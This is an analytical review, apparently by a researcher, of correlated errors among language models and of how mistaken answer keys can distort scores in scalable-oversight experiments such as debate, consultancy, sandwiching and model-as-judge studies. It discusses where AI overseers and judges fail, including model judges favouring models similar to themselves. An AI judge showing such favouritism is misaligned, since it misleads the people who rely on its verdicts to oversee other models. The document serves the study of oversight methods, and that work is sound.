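*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used three sets of model responses. Two came from public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. Hugging Face's covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options, and Stanford's Helm covered 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options. For the third, 20 models rated how well the resume matched the job description in 1,800 pairs, and the researchers rated 450 pairs for comparison.

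Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, so Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong option. On Helm they did so 60% of the time on average, while random choices would have matched 33% of the time. On Hugging Face the figures were 42.3% and 12.7%. One Helm pair, from Google and the company Writer, both missed about 22% of the exam and gave the same answer on 99.87% of those questions. The researchers knew of no public link between the two models.

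Shared origins explain some of this. On Hugging Face, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points to a pair's rate, and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. But more accurate models also had more similar errors after the researchers controlled for such factors. On Helm, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average had a rate 13.5 points higher than two models of average accuracy.

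These rates fit into the identity for scores. Let *w* be the share of mis-keyed questions on which the overseer is wrong in any way, and *s* the share of those wrong answers that match the key's. The repeat rate is then *ws* and the correction rate is 1 − *w*, so

r − q = w(1 + s) − 1

The score is too high when *w* is above 1/(1 + *s*). If wrong answers on a four-option question are random, an overseer must miss more than 75% of the mis-keyed questions for its score to be too high. At Helm's rate of 60%, the threshold falls to 62.5%. Kim and colleagues compared models with other models, so their figure applies to a key written by a model, and an expert's key could have a different rate.

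### Agreement beyond what accuracy predicts

Kim and colleagues use only the questions that both models got wrong. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) uses all the questions and subtracts the agreement expected from the models' accuracies alone.

They start from error consistency, a measure that other researchers had devised to compare image classifiers with people. It takes the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong, then works out what that share would be if the errors were independent:

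expected = acc₁ × acc₂ + (1 − acc₁)(1 − acc₂)

Two independent models with 90% accuracy would be right together or wrong together on 82% of questions. With 50% accuracy, the figure is 50%. Error consistency is the excess over this expectation, as a fraction of the largest possible excess:

(observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Goel and colleagues changed how both quantities are calculated, because error consistency treats two different wrong answers as agreement and ignores how sure each model is. For each question, they multiply the probabilities that the two models give to an option and add up the products over all the options. The sum is the chance that the models would give the same answer if each drew one at random from its own probabilities. Averaged over the questions, it is the observed agreement. The expected agreement assumes that each model always gives its average probability,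 p̄, to the correct option and divides the rest evenly among the others. With *n* options,

expected = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) / (n − 1)

They call the result CAPA. It is 0 for models that agree only as much as independent ones would, and it can't go above 1 or below −1. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly and are certain of every answer. Their expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or 65.3%. If they actually agree on 75% of the questions, CAPA is 0.097/0.347, or 0.28.

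Researchers tested whether AI judges favour models like themselves by having 39 models answer 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, once as multiple choice and once in free text. Nine judge models then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without seeing a reference answer. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge. The correlation between a model's similarity to a judge and the score that judge gave it averaged 0.84 across the nine judges. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as right, compared with 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

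Much of the 0.84 correlation reflects accuracy, because a good judge resembles good models and rightly gives them high marks. Once Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlations were between 0.35 and 0.65, but statistically significant for every judge. But they measured accuracy with MMLU-Pro's key, so if a judge and the models similar to it were right on some questions where the key was wrong, part of the remaining favouritism was deserved.

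Similarity also matters when one model's answers train another. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a larger model learns from a smaller model's labels and often ends up more accurate than its supervisor. Goel and colleagues tried this with 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks. Training raised the larger models' average accuracy from 75.1% to 82.5%, above their supervisors' 79.2%. The larger models gained more on tasks where they differed more from the supervisor (a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain). Controlling for the accuracy gap between the two models reduced this correlation to −0.35, so the effect of similarity itself is much more modest.

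Some direct evidence still suggests that the students learned things only the supervisor knew. The researchers also trained a version of each larger model on correct answers. Where that version was wrong and the supervisor was right, the student trained by the supervisor was right 42.2% of the time. A supervisor with the same gaps in knowledge as its student could not have taught it those answers.

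Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in the same group. More accurate models were more similar to each other, both on MMLU-Pro and on a set of reasoning tasks, and similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions. They don't claim that similarity causes judges' favouritism or limits gains from training. Testing either idea would require a way to make a model less similar to others without making it worse.

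### When a wrong key makes models look alike

Both measures use an answer key to determine which answers are wrong, so when a question is mis-keyed, two models that both give the true answer appear to make the same mistake. The table shows the size of this effect for two models with independent errors on four-option questions.

| True accuracy of each model | Same wrong answer, perfect key | Same wrong answer, key with 5% errors | CAPA, perfect key | CAPA, key with 5% errors |
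|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 33% | 37% | 0 | 0.03 |
| 90% | 33% | 78% | 0 | 0.28 |

Accurate models make few real errors, so most of their apparent errors are on questions where the answer key is wrong. A faulty key alone can therefore make better models look more alike. This effect probably explains little of the trend that Goel and colleagues found, since even Llama-3.1-70B got only about half of the MMLU-Pro questions right, but it could matter a great deal for newer models.

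*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges on 400 pairs of responses from RewardBench, which labels the better response in each pair. The judges matched 91% to 93% of the labels. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Five weaker judges, all small open-weight models, matched only 66% of the labels, but their errors had a correlation of 0.20. The correlation between the errors of the strong and weak judges was 0.07. Adjusting for how hard the weak judges found each pair barely changed the correlation among the strong ones.

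If 5% of the labels were wrong, completely independent judges would produce nearly the same numbers. Each judge would need a true accuracy of 96.7% to match 92% of the labels, and the judges would usually all disagree with the same wrong labels. Their apparent errors would then have a correlation of 0.56 and coincide 7.5 times as often as expected by chance. Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels by flipping up to 10% at random, which raised the average correlation only from 0.208 to 0.226. But they ran that test on the weaker judges, and wrong labels have little effect on the correlation between weaker judges' errors.

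The labels are also open to doubt because Hossain and colleagues used the second version of RewardBench, in which models supplied the labels for several categories. Kohli (2026) avoided that version for this reason in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. The labels for factual questions came from a consensus of GPT-4o and Claude, and two of the three judges in Hossain and colleagues' study are later models from the same families. The count of shared errors is too low where those judges repeat the labels' mistakes and too high where they correct them. Any two of the three judges both disagreed with the label on only about 20 of the 400 pairs, so people could recheck all of those cases.

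### Fifteen models on Colombian law

In October 2026, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues tested 15 models without internet access for their paper *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). On the 305 multiple-choice questions, models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The paper doesn't explain how this average was calculated. If it is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, a question that only one model failed would count as complete agreement.

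The voting result doesn't have this ambiguity. The majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, and the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 90.5%. At least one model gave the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the most popular answer was often wrong. Models of similar accuracy tended to give similar answers, even when different companies made them. Claude Opus 4.5's answers, for example, were closer to Gemini's than to Claude Sonnet 4.5's.

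Law students and the project's legal team wrote the questions, and three specialists validated them. In most areas of law, a single specialist validated the questions, and no second specialist answered them independently. Manrique and colleagues examined the ten hardest questions and gave a likely reason each was hard. One had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)", one was ambiguous, and one depended on a point that legal scholars dispute. Nearly all the models rejected the key on these three questions, but that is poor evidence that the models were wrong. On other questions, the models did seem to share a weakness, such as overlooking "both" or "none of the above" when that was the correct answer.

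### Human and model errors on the same questions

None of this shows that models repeat experts' mistakes. It's plausible, because models learn from text that experts and other people wrote, and the ImageNet classifiers did learn errors from people's labels. But models could also share errors with each other for reasons unrelated to experts, such as similar training methods. The best evidence comes from comparing people's and models' answers to the same questions.

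Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, compared human and AI answers to 3,957 questions on tasks like spotting deception or an unsafe plan. They recruited 416 people online and took the most common answer of three people per question. These committees were right on 62.5% of the questions, and Anthropic's Sonnet model on 65.3%. When Sonnet was wrong, the committee was wrong 63% of the time, compared with 24% when Sonnet was right. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.41, lower than the 0.60 between the errors of Sonnet and Google's Gemini.

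Wrong labels probably contributed little here. Shi and colleagues required the labels to be at least 90% accurate. At these levels of accuracy, a key with 10% errors would produce an apparent correlation of only about 0.06 between two independent judges on two-option questions. A bigger limitation is that the raters weren't experts, and the researchers chose tasks that models found difficult.

Experts and models made nearly independent errors in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, a 2026 paper that compared the majority view of 48 experts with two fine-tuned models on 89 research pitches in management. The experts were wrong on 52 pitches and the models on 33. Both were wrong on 20, close to the 19 or so expected if their errors were independent. However, the experts were right on only 42% of the pitches, and judging research ideas is very different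 from answering questions with settled answers.

Two studies of ordinary people and students suggest more overlap between human and model errors. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) found moderate correlations between the probabilities that models gave to wrong options and how often students chose them. Small models resembled students about as much as large ones did. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that people and models often fail on the same everyday problems, and that different models share even odd-looking failures. Experts are less likely than students to make beginners' mistakes, so these results may not apply to expert answer keys.

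In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), experts and models appraised the same cancer research papers. The models tended to name the same limitations as one another, while the experts generally named different, complementary ones. This compares what they noticed, not their errors, but it also suggests that models are more like each other than like experts.

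The comparisons suggest that people and models share some errors, but fewer than models share with each other. They don't measure how often an AI overseer repeats the errors in an expert's answer key. The revised questions in HLE-Verified come closest to measuring this, but the exam's filter had already removed most of the errors that models would have repeated.

### Keys that models draft, check or vote on

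When a model helps make the answer key, the errors it shares with other models directly affect their scores. Kim and colleagues used the answers of each company's best model as the key for all the other models. Each key overstated the accuracy of models less accurate than the one that supplied it, especially those from the same company, and understated the accuracy of more accurate ones.

An assistant related to the key's author can also make a protocol look better than it is. In one arm of the experiment by Shi and colleagues, raters saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale. The committees' accuracy fell slightly, from 62.5% to 61.7%. It rose on questions Sonnet answered correctly but dropped from 36.7% to 20.6% on those Sonnet got wrong. If Sonnet had also written the key and every question had two options, the committees would have scored 71.8% without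 help and 82.1% with it. The assistance would have appeared to raise accuracy by about ten points, although it lowered it slightly.

Sometimes a model writes only the wrong options. *Before Words, Beyond Speech* (2026) tested 17 models on questions about children's nonverbal behaviour. In 896 of the questions, an expert wrote one wrong option and the model Qwen3-VL-32B wrote two. When the tested models made a mistake, they chose each model-written option about 39% of the time and the expert's 22% of the time. Models from the Qwen family behaved much like the rest. Models in general therefore seem more likely to choose a wrong answer if another model wrote it as a plausible option, and if such an answer ended up in the key, AI overseers would be unusually likely to match it.

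A second model is a weaker check on a draft key than it appears. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, gave 12 models a problem together with a proposed answer, for example a calculator's report that 4 × 28 + 15 is 137 (it is 127). Models were more likely to adopt a wrong answer if they already considered it probable, so a checker is most likely to approve the mistakes it would have made itself. In logic problems, models that had correctly rejected an invalid answer when asked only to check it still used it 93% to 100% of the time when it came with the problem. Having the checker answer each question before it sees the draft would be safer, but as with AI audits like FrontierMath's, any mistakes in the key that the checker also makes on its own would remain.

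Adding more models to a vote helps less than their number suggests. Kohli estimated how many independent votes a panel is worth with a formula from survey statistics:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, on 1,000 sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes their nine votes worth about 2.2 independent votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member.

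Kohli reports that panels of people on the same kind of questions are worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes, based on ten labels per question drawn at random from the pool. The comparison favors people because those draws are independent by design and the answer key came from the same pool.

The e-commerce dataset *SynthAVE* (2026) used a vote among 21 combinations of model and prompt to label products. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so the 21 votes were worth about 2.6 independent ones. The panel's labels were still more accurate than those of any single member.

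It also made them harder to use for testing related models. If the vote of the 15 models on Colombian law had become the answer key, a lawyer who answered all 305 questions correctly would have scored 84.3%. Gemini, which answered 29 wrongly, could have scored up to 93.8% if the vote shared all 29 errors.

Keeping only the questions on which every model agrees doesn't solve the problem. Kohli's nine judges all agreed on 319 sentence pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of them, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. If these verdicts were the answer key, each of the nine models would score 100%, while people who always gave the majority label would score 90.9%.

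*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) proposes that hospitals measure how far an AI tool's errors overlap with their own clinicians' before they deploy it. Builders of answer keys could allow a similar check by recording which models drafted, suggested or approved each answer. Researchers could then score AI overseers separately on the answers that no model had influenced. If an overseer beats human experts only on the model-influenced answers, it may be sharing the key's mistakes. For the comparison to be fair, the two groups of questions would need to be similar in subject and difficulty.

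## Debate and sandwiching experiments: what their keys could hide

People produced most of the answer keys in the best-known oversight experiments, so the judge's errors have to be compared with those of the people who wrote and checked the questions. Researchers ran four of these experiments between 2022 and 2024. Newer models have since overtaken the ones they used, so the scores are out of date, but the scoring method would work the same way with any later model.

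Three of the four compare debate with consultancy. In a debate, two experts argue for opposite answers in front of a judge who knows less than they do. In a consultancy, the judge questions a single expert, who argues for the wrong answer half the time.

### Four experiments and their keys

The sandwiching trial by Bowman and colleagues drew 100 random questions for each condition from MMLU and from QuALITY, a story-comprehension test. On MMLU, people working with the assistant matched the key on 75.4% of questions, compared with 57.2% for people alone and 65.6% for the best model-only method. On QuALITY, the figures were 76.8%, 48.6% and 66.9%, in the same order. The expert scores, 90% for MMLU and 93.5% for QuALITY, came from earlier publications, and the MMLU score was a guess at what a committee of experts would achieve.

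*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used people as the experts, including 12 members of New York University's debate team. The debaters had read a science-fiction story from QuALITY, while the judge saw only their arguments and the short passages they quoted. Judges matched the key in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, judges matched the key in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, too close to tell apart.

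A year later, models did better as debaters. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument and another copy picked the most persuasive. Human judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 test questions and matched the key 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy. Model judges matched it 76% of the time with debate and 54% with consultancy.

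Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, replaced the human judges with models and expanded the questions to nine tasks, with 128 questions from each. Debate beat consultancy on every task but had mixed results against a judge model that answered the question alone.

| Experiment | Source of the key | What the researchers did about faulty questions |
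|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues | Published answers to MMLU and QuALITY | Used a corrected version of MMLU after finding formatting errors in pilots |
| Michael and colleagues | QuALITY | Kept questions that every unhurried reader had got right, and asked debaters to rate the keyed answer afterwards |
| Khan and colleagues | QuALITY | Also required every unhurried reader to call the question clear, and reviewed the questions for human judges by hand |
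| Kenton and colleagues | Nine tasks built from existing datasets | Dropped one MMLU subject, business ethics, and examined 24 failed debates |

### What unanimous readers let through

The QuALITY key began with crowd workers, who read a whole story and wrote questions about it, each with four possible answers. Other workers then answered the questions with no time limit. According to *QuALITY* (2021), the paper that introduced the dataset, these readers earned a 50-cent bonus on each question if both their answer and their judgment of whether the question was clear agreed with the majority. The bonus rewards careful reading, but also guessing what other people will say. The researchers discarded questions that most readers found ambiguous or unanswerable.

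Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues drew on the QuALITY-HARD part of the dataset, where a question counts as hard if most of five readers given only 45 seconds with the story got it wrong. Both teams kept only the questions that every unhurried reader got right. Each question had few such readers. Of the questions used by Michael and colleagues, 59% had three and 41% had five.

The test with hurried readers does not remove wrong keys, so only the unhurried readers can catch them. If five readers guess among four options, a majority will miss the keyed answer about 90% of the time, whether or not the key is right.

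Requiring several readers to agree is a good way to catch slips. If each reader independently has a one-in-ten chance of a momentary lapse that leads to a particular wrong answer, three readers will all give that answer only once in a thousand questions. But if a misleading passage draws 80% of readers to the same wrong answer, three readers will all give it 51% of the time, and five readers 33% of the time.

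Suppose the writers of 1,000 questions key 50 wrongly, 25 through lapses of this kind and 25 through a misreading that 80% of people share. Three readers check each question, and each reader gets a correctly keyed question right 92% of the time. The unanimity rule then keeps 740 of the 950 correctly keyed questions, none of the lapses and 13 of the shared misreadings. This lowers the key error rate from 5% to 1.7%, but the remaining errors are all ones that other people tend to make too.

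Suppose an overseer who is as likely as the readers to make each mistake answers these questions, which have two options each. Before the check, the overseer repeats 10% of the lapses and 80% of the misreadings, so by the identity the score is half a point too low. After the check, the overseer repeats 80% of the remaining errors, and the score is one point too high. Using five readers lowers the key error rate only to 1.3%.

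Requiring unanimity also discards any question on which one reader noticed something the others missed. The reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam had several such cases.

Experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote the questions in GPQA, one of the datasets that Kenton and colleagues used, and other experts in the same subject answered them as a check. This catches a writer's mistake but not an error that the whole field shares.

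### Judges who had to predict the key

Michael and colleagues knew that some keyed answers were arguable or wrong, so they told judges to work out which answer the question's writer had marked as correct. They also explained to judges and debaters how the dataset had been made. In their words, debates then "reduce to judgments about the data generating process", including the kinds of mistakes a question writer might make.

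Instructing judges to choose the answer the question writer intended keeps the game fair, but it means a high score is evidence of skill at predicting the key. A judge who sees that the text supports one answer but suspects that the writer meant the other should choose the other. If the question is mis-keyed, following the instructions leads that judge to repeat the key's error.

The scoring also rewarded agreement with the key, even when the key was wrong. Judges gave a probability for each answer, and their score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability on the keyed answer, minus a small penalty for each extra round. A judge who is 99% sure of the true answer to a mis-keyed question loses about 6.6 points, about seven times the average loss of 0.89 in human debates. Judges' pay didn't depend on the score, but a leaderboard ranked them by it.

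After each debate, the participants saw the keyed answer, and they met regularly to discuss debates that had gone wrong. The two best judges matched the key in all 36 debates they judged between them. If 3% of the keyed answers were wrong, the chance that none of the 36 was affected would be about one in three, and if 7.5% were wrong, it would be about 6%. This calculation is rough because some debates shared a question and these were the two best judges of the group. They may still have matched some wrong keys.

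Bowman and colleagues also showed participants the right answer after every question, but they seem to have learned little from this. Their accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7 points between the first and second halves of the work.

Khan and colleagues gave their judges no feedback after the initial training. They selected 21 of 30 candidates by how well they agreed with each other and explained their choices, without using the key. Selecting for agreement favours people who make common mistakes over those who make unusual ones or see what others don't. Still, the study found the same ten-point lead for debate without letting judges learn the key's patterns, so feedback probably didn't create the lead in the earlier study. However, both experiments used the QuALITY key, so they would share any misreading in it.

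### Could wrong keys produce a ten-point lead?

By the earlier formula for two options, wrong keys change a gap by twice the key error rate times the difference in repeat rates. They could create the whole ten-point lead only if debate judges repeated more of the key's errors than consultancy judges did. Even if debate judges repeated every error and consultancy judges none, 5% of the questions would need to have wrong keys.

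| Key error rate | Largest lead that wrong keys could create | Difference in repeat rates needed for a false ten-point lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 points | Impossible |
| 3% | 6 points | Impossible |
| 5% | 10 points | 100 percentage points |
| 8% | 16 points | 63 percentage points |
| 13% | 26 points | 38 percentage points |

Michael and colleagues give some idea of which row applies. After each debate, the debaters, who had read the whole story, rated whether the keyed answer was correct. They called it wrong or leaning wrong 3% of the time, and equally arguable 10% of the time. If only the 3% were mis-keyed, wrong keys could not explain the lead. If half of the arguable answers were also wrong, 8% of the keys would be wrong, and they could explain the lead only if the repeat rates were 63 points apart.

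It is also unrealistic to assume that consultancy judges never repeat the key's errors, because half of the consultants on mis-keyed questions would be arguing for the key's false answer. In human consultancies, judges accepted the false answer 40% of the time when the consultant argued for it. They must have accepted the true answer roughly 88% of the time when the consultant argued for that, for an overall score of 74%. If they treated mis-keyed questions the same way, they would repeat about 26% of the key's errors. Debate judges could then be at most 74 points worse than consultancy judges on those questions, and the key would need to be wrong on at least 6.8% of all questions.

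If the judges' errors are independent of the key's, which is the most natural assumption, wrong keys shrink the measured lead instead of creating it. A true lead of 10.6 points would be measured as 10 if 3% of the key's answers were wrong, and so would a true lead of 11.9 points if 8% were wrong.

Errors in the key could change the statistical significance of the lead more easily than its size. The published percentages correspond to 24 wrong verdicts in debates and 25 in consultancies, and the difference has a p-value of 0.04. If one debate verdict that matched the key had been wrong, the same test would give about 0.06, above the conventional threshold of 0.05. If one that contradicted the key had been right, it would give 0.03. In the comparison with GPT-4 as the expert, the gap was only two points, and a key error rate of 1% could in principle create or hide it.

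Khan and colleagues' experiment is a coarser measure still. It has 47 test questions, so each mis-keyed one makes up 2.1% of the test. Three such questions would be enough to put debate ten points ahead of consultancy when the two were equally accurate, if every debate judge repeated the errors and every consultancy judge corrected them.

The re-annotation mentioned earlier flagged about 6% of MMLU questions for possible errors. If all of them were mis-keyed, wrong keys could distort a gap in the trial by Bowman and colleagues by up to 12.5 points. That is more than the 9.8 points by which assisted people beat the model alone, but less than the 18.2 points by which they beat unassisted people. The bound is looser than it looks because assisted and unassisted people answered different samples of 100 questions, and one sample could easily have contained three or four more wrong keys than the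 other.

### When neither offered answer is true

QuALITY questions have four options, but the judges in the debate experiments saw only the keyed answer and the "best distractor", the wrong option that readers with no time limit most often named as tempting. If the keyed answer is false, the true one may be among the two options the researchers left out, in which case both debaters argue for a false answer.

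On such a question, no judge can gain true accuracy, but a judge who picks the keyed answer gains a point. The correction rate is zero, so the error can only raise the score above true accuracy. If one protocol repeats every error of this kind and another repeats none, each mis-keyed question moves the gap between them by one question, half as much as an ordinary key error would. If all the errors were like this, at least 10% of the questions would have to be mis-keyed to create a ten-point lead.

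How often the true answer to a mis-keyed question appears as the second option depends on how the researchers choose that option. A true answer that the question writer missed will probably tempt readers, so researchers who pick the best distractor will often pick the true answer. For the multiple-choice datasets, Kenton and colleagues generally paired the keyed answer with a random option marked wrong. If a mis-keyed question has four options, the true answer then appears only a third of the time. On average, each such question can move the gap by up to 4/3 of a question, so a false ten-point lead would need a key error rate of at least 7.5%.

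Judges who may answer only A or B can't report that both answers are wrong, but a third choice, "neither answer is right", would let them. Michael and colleagues let judges express doubt through their probabilities, but a judge who thinks both answers are false would say 50%, as would one who can't decide between them.

### What the error analyses looked for

All three debate experiments examine cases in which the judge disagreed with the answer key. A recheck limited to these disagreements misses cases in which the judge was marked correct for making the same mistake as the key.

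Michael and colleagues labelled each wrong verdict with one or more causes. One cause, "Bad Question", meant that the question rested on a false assumption or the keyed answer was plainly wrong. They gave this label to 13% of the wrong verdicts in debates (three) and 4% of those in consultancies (one). Counting these four verdicts as correct would raise debate's lead over consultancy from 10.4 points to 11.4.

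The debaters' ratings allow a rough estimate of how often the judge matched a wrong key. If 3% of keyed answers were wrong, that would affect about five of the 154 debates and three of the 96 consultancies. Subtracting the wrong keys found among the disputes leaves about two of each in which the judge matched a wrong key. Debate would then have lost credit unfairly in three cases and gained it in two, while consultancy would have lost it in one and gained it in two. Debate's corrected lead would be about 12 percentage points. A single case would change these numbers noticeably, and "Bad Question" includes questions whose key was not at fault, so the estimate mainly shows that the data don't suggest debate's lead is false.

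Khan and colleagues examined 161 wrong verdicts by reading the transcripts, the judges' explanations and the relevant parts of the stories. Their list of 13 causes doesn't include a wrong answer key. In debates, the most common cause was that the debater for the keyed answer chose poor quotations (67%). In consultancies, the most common cause was that the judge couldn't get the crucial evidence out of a consultant arguing for the other answer (74%).

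The strict selection of questions may have removed every wrong key. But analysts who assume the key is correct will describe a wrong key as some other problem. They found the keyed answer hard to demonstrate with quotations in 26% of the wrong debate verdicts, and found that it required large inferences or guesses beyond the text in 14%. Both would be likely if the text didn't support the answer. For consultancies, the figures were 5% and 4%. Even if the key was wrong in every case that required large inferences, that would be about eight debates and four consultancies, and correcting them would add less than a point to debate's lead.

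Khan and colleagues also pooled six debate judges' verdicts on each question, weighted by confidence, and the pooled answer matched the key 95% to 98% of the time. If most judges had rejected a wrong key, the pooled answer would have counted as an error, so this could have happened on only about two of the 47 questions. On any other question with a wrong key, most judges must have given the same wrong answer, and pooling their votes would have hidden the mistake even more thoroughly.

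Those pooled scores are also higher than the 92.5% that Michael and colleagues estimated as the best a judge could do, given the debaters' doubts about the key. The stricter rule about ambiguity probably accounts for much of the difference, but a difference would also appear if judges matched keyed answers that were open to doubt.

It would have helped if Khan and colleagues had asked people to read the stories and answer the 47 questions. They instead cited the 89% that unhurried readers scored on QuALITY-HARD as a lower limit. A model that could read the story matched the key 92.5% of the time, but nobody reports how many of its disagreements with the key were the model's mistakes.

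### Nine tasks with different kinds of key

Kenton and colleagues' nine tasks have keys from very different sources, so we can ask whether debate does well only where the key could contain shared mistakes. PrOntoQA is the most useful task for this. A program generates its logic puzzles from a set of rules, such as "Fae is a cat", and also works out the answers. A wrong key would have to come from a programming fault, and the judge and debaters would have no reason to make the same mistake.

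Debate beat consultancy on PrOntoQA, as it did on the other tasks. Among the four experiments, this is the best evidence that wrong keys don't explain debate's lead. However, the judges were models, and the comparison doesn't show how large the lead would be on questions with better keys.

The causes of failure also differed between the two kinds of task. Kenton and colleagues read 12 failed debates from PrOntoQA and 12 from TruthfulQA, a set of questions chosen to elicit common falsehoods from models. In 11 of the PrOntoQA failures the judge made a logical error, and in the other the debater for the true answer argued badly. In 6 of the TruthfulQA failures the question was ambiguous, and the debater for the supposedly wrong answer won by reading it in a way that supported that answer.

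An ambiguous question has an effect similar to a wrong key, because a judge who accepts a reasonable reading loses the point if the key assumes a different one. A debater who searches for such readings will find more of them than a judge answering alone, which may make debate look worse than direct answering on loosely worded questions. Twelve debates from one dataset are too few to estimate how much worse. Another failure depended on outside information that the judge couldn't check.

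For GSM8KQA, the school mathematics task, Kenton and colleagues had an older Gemini model write 32 short programs to solve each problem. The "correct" option is a program that produces the answer in the GSM8K key, and the "incorrect" option is one that produces a different answer. If the key is wrong, the question can exist only if at least one of the 32 programs produced the same wrong answer. This filter removes errors that no model would reproduce, such as a misplaced digit, but can keep reasoning mistakes that models also make. The filter for Humanity's Last Exam did the opposite, removing the errors that models repeat. The main debaters were also Gemini models.

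GPQA appears in two versions, and a wrong key affects them differently. In the closed version, everyone sees only the question and two answers. In the extractive version, the debaters also receive the expert's explanation of the keyed answer and quote from it to the judge. If the expert was wrong, the debater arguing for the true answer has to build a case from flawed reasoning written to support the wrong answer. Each quotation also carries a mark confirming that it appears in the explanation. The judge will then probably repeat the expert's error nearly every time.

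Suppose 5% of the key's answers are wrong, and judges repeat all of these errors when they rely on the expert's explanation but only a quarter of them when they answer without it. Scored against the key, the explanation would seem to improve accuracy by 7.5 points more than it does. Kenton and colleagues found that judges with direct access to the article did best on extractive tasks, and on GPQA some of that advantage could come from judges repeating the expert's errors. This is less likely with the stories in QuALITY, because their authors weren't trying to justify an answer.

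Errors in the answer keys could matter most for the comparisons between debate and direct answering, where the gaps were small. On the closed tasks, GPT-3.5 judged better with debate than with direct answering (p = 0.037), Gemini 1.0 Pro may have done better too (p = 0.1), and Gemini 1.5 Pro, judging debates between copies of itself, did worse with debate.

### Which protocols repeat the key's errors

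A direct answer depends on what the overseer already believes, so an AI model will tend to repeat errors that it and the experts learned from the same material. Bowman and colleagues note that multiple-choice questions like theirs are common on the web, so their assistant had some practice at the task. It might have seen some of the published wrong answers.

Assigned consultancy partly protects the score from the expert's beliefs. The consultant argues for each answer half of the time, so a judge who simply trusts the consultant will choose the key's wrong answer on half of the mis-keyed questions, and the score stays unbiased. Only the judge's own beliefs, or a difference in how persuasively the consultant argues for the two answers, can bias it.

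The protection disappears in open consultancy, where the consultant chooses which answer to defend. Kenton and colleagues found that judges were equally convinced whether the consultant's choice was right or wrong. The judge therefore adopts the consultant's errors, including any that the consultant shares with the key.

Suppose that the consultant believes the key's wrong answer on 80% of mis-keyed questions and that the judge follows the consultant 90% of the time. The judge's repeat rate is

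0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

In open debate, one debater chooses an answer and an opponent argues for the other. Kenton and colleagues found that judges followed the chosen answer less often than in open consultancy. If the model believes the key's answer on 80% of mis-keyed questions and judges follow the model's choice 70% of the time, the repeat rate is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.62. With 5% key errors, open consultancy would gain 1.2 points on open debate from those errors alone. If the model believed the key's answer on only 20% of mis-keyed questions, open debate would gain the 1.2 points instead. Telling which case applies requires knowing how often the model shares the expert's mistakes.

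The same uncertainty affects the strongest evidence for open debate. When the expert had chosen the wrong answer, judges did much better in open debate than in open consultancy. "Wrong" here means that the expert disagreed with the key, which happened on 16% of questions in the closed tasks. If 5% of the key's answers were wrong and the model gave the true answer to 60% of those questions, the expert would be right in 3 of those 16 points, or about a fifth of the cases. A judge who resisted the expert's argument in those cases would be scored as correct despite being wrong.

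In ordinary debate, where both sides have an advocate, the judge's chance of seeing past a wrong key depends largely on why the key is wrong. If the question writer and the readers overlooked a passage in the story, the opposing debater has good reason to quote it, and the judge may well reach the true answer. A single well-chosen passage can decide a debate, since judges in human debates needed to see only 3.5% of the story on average. In consultancy, if the consultant is defending the key, there is no opponent to quote the passage.

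If the key is wrong because of a belief that everyone involved shares, debate may not help, because the outcome reflects the model's beliefs more than the quality of the debate. Khan and colleagues found that models trained to be honest and helpful tend to give way when defending an answer they think is false, especially in mathematics and on general-knowledge questions. A model that knows the keyed answer is wrong will therefore defend it badly, and the judge will choose the correct answer and be marked wrong. If the model shares the expert's mistake, it will give way while defending the correct answer, and the judge will choose the same wrong answer as the key.

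The QuALITY experiments provide little evidence about shared beliefs. The stories are fiction, and in 91% of the debates the judge began with a probability between 45% and 55% for each answer. Michael and colleagues list as a limitation that they didn't test judges with strong opinions. The lack of strong opinions also protects their result from misconceptions about the world, so any errors the judges shared with the key would come mainly from misreading the text or guessing what the writer had in mind. A judge of answers about medicine or economics would bring far more beliefs to the task, and the experts who wrote the key would share many of them.

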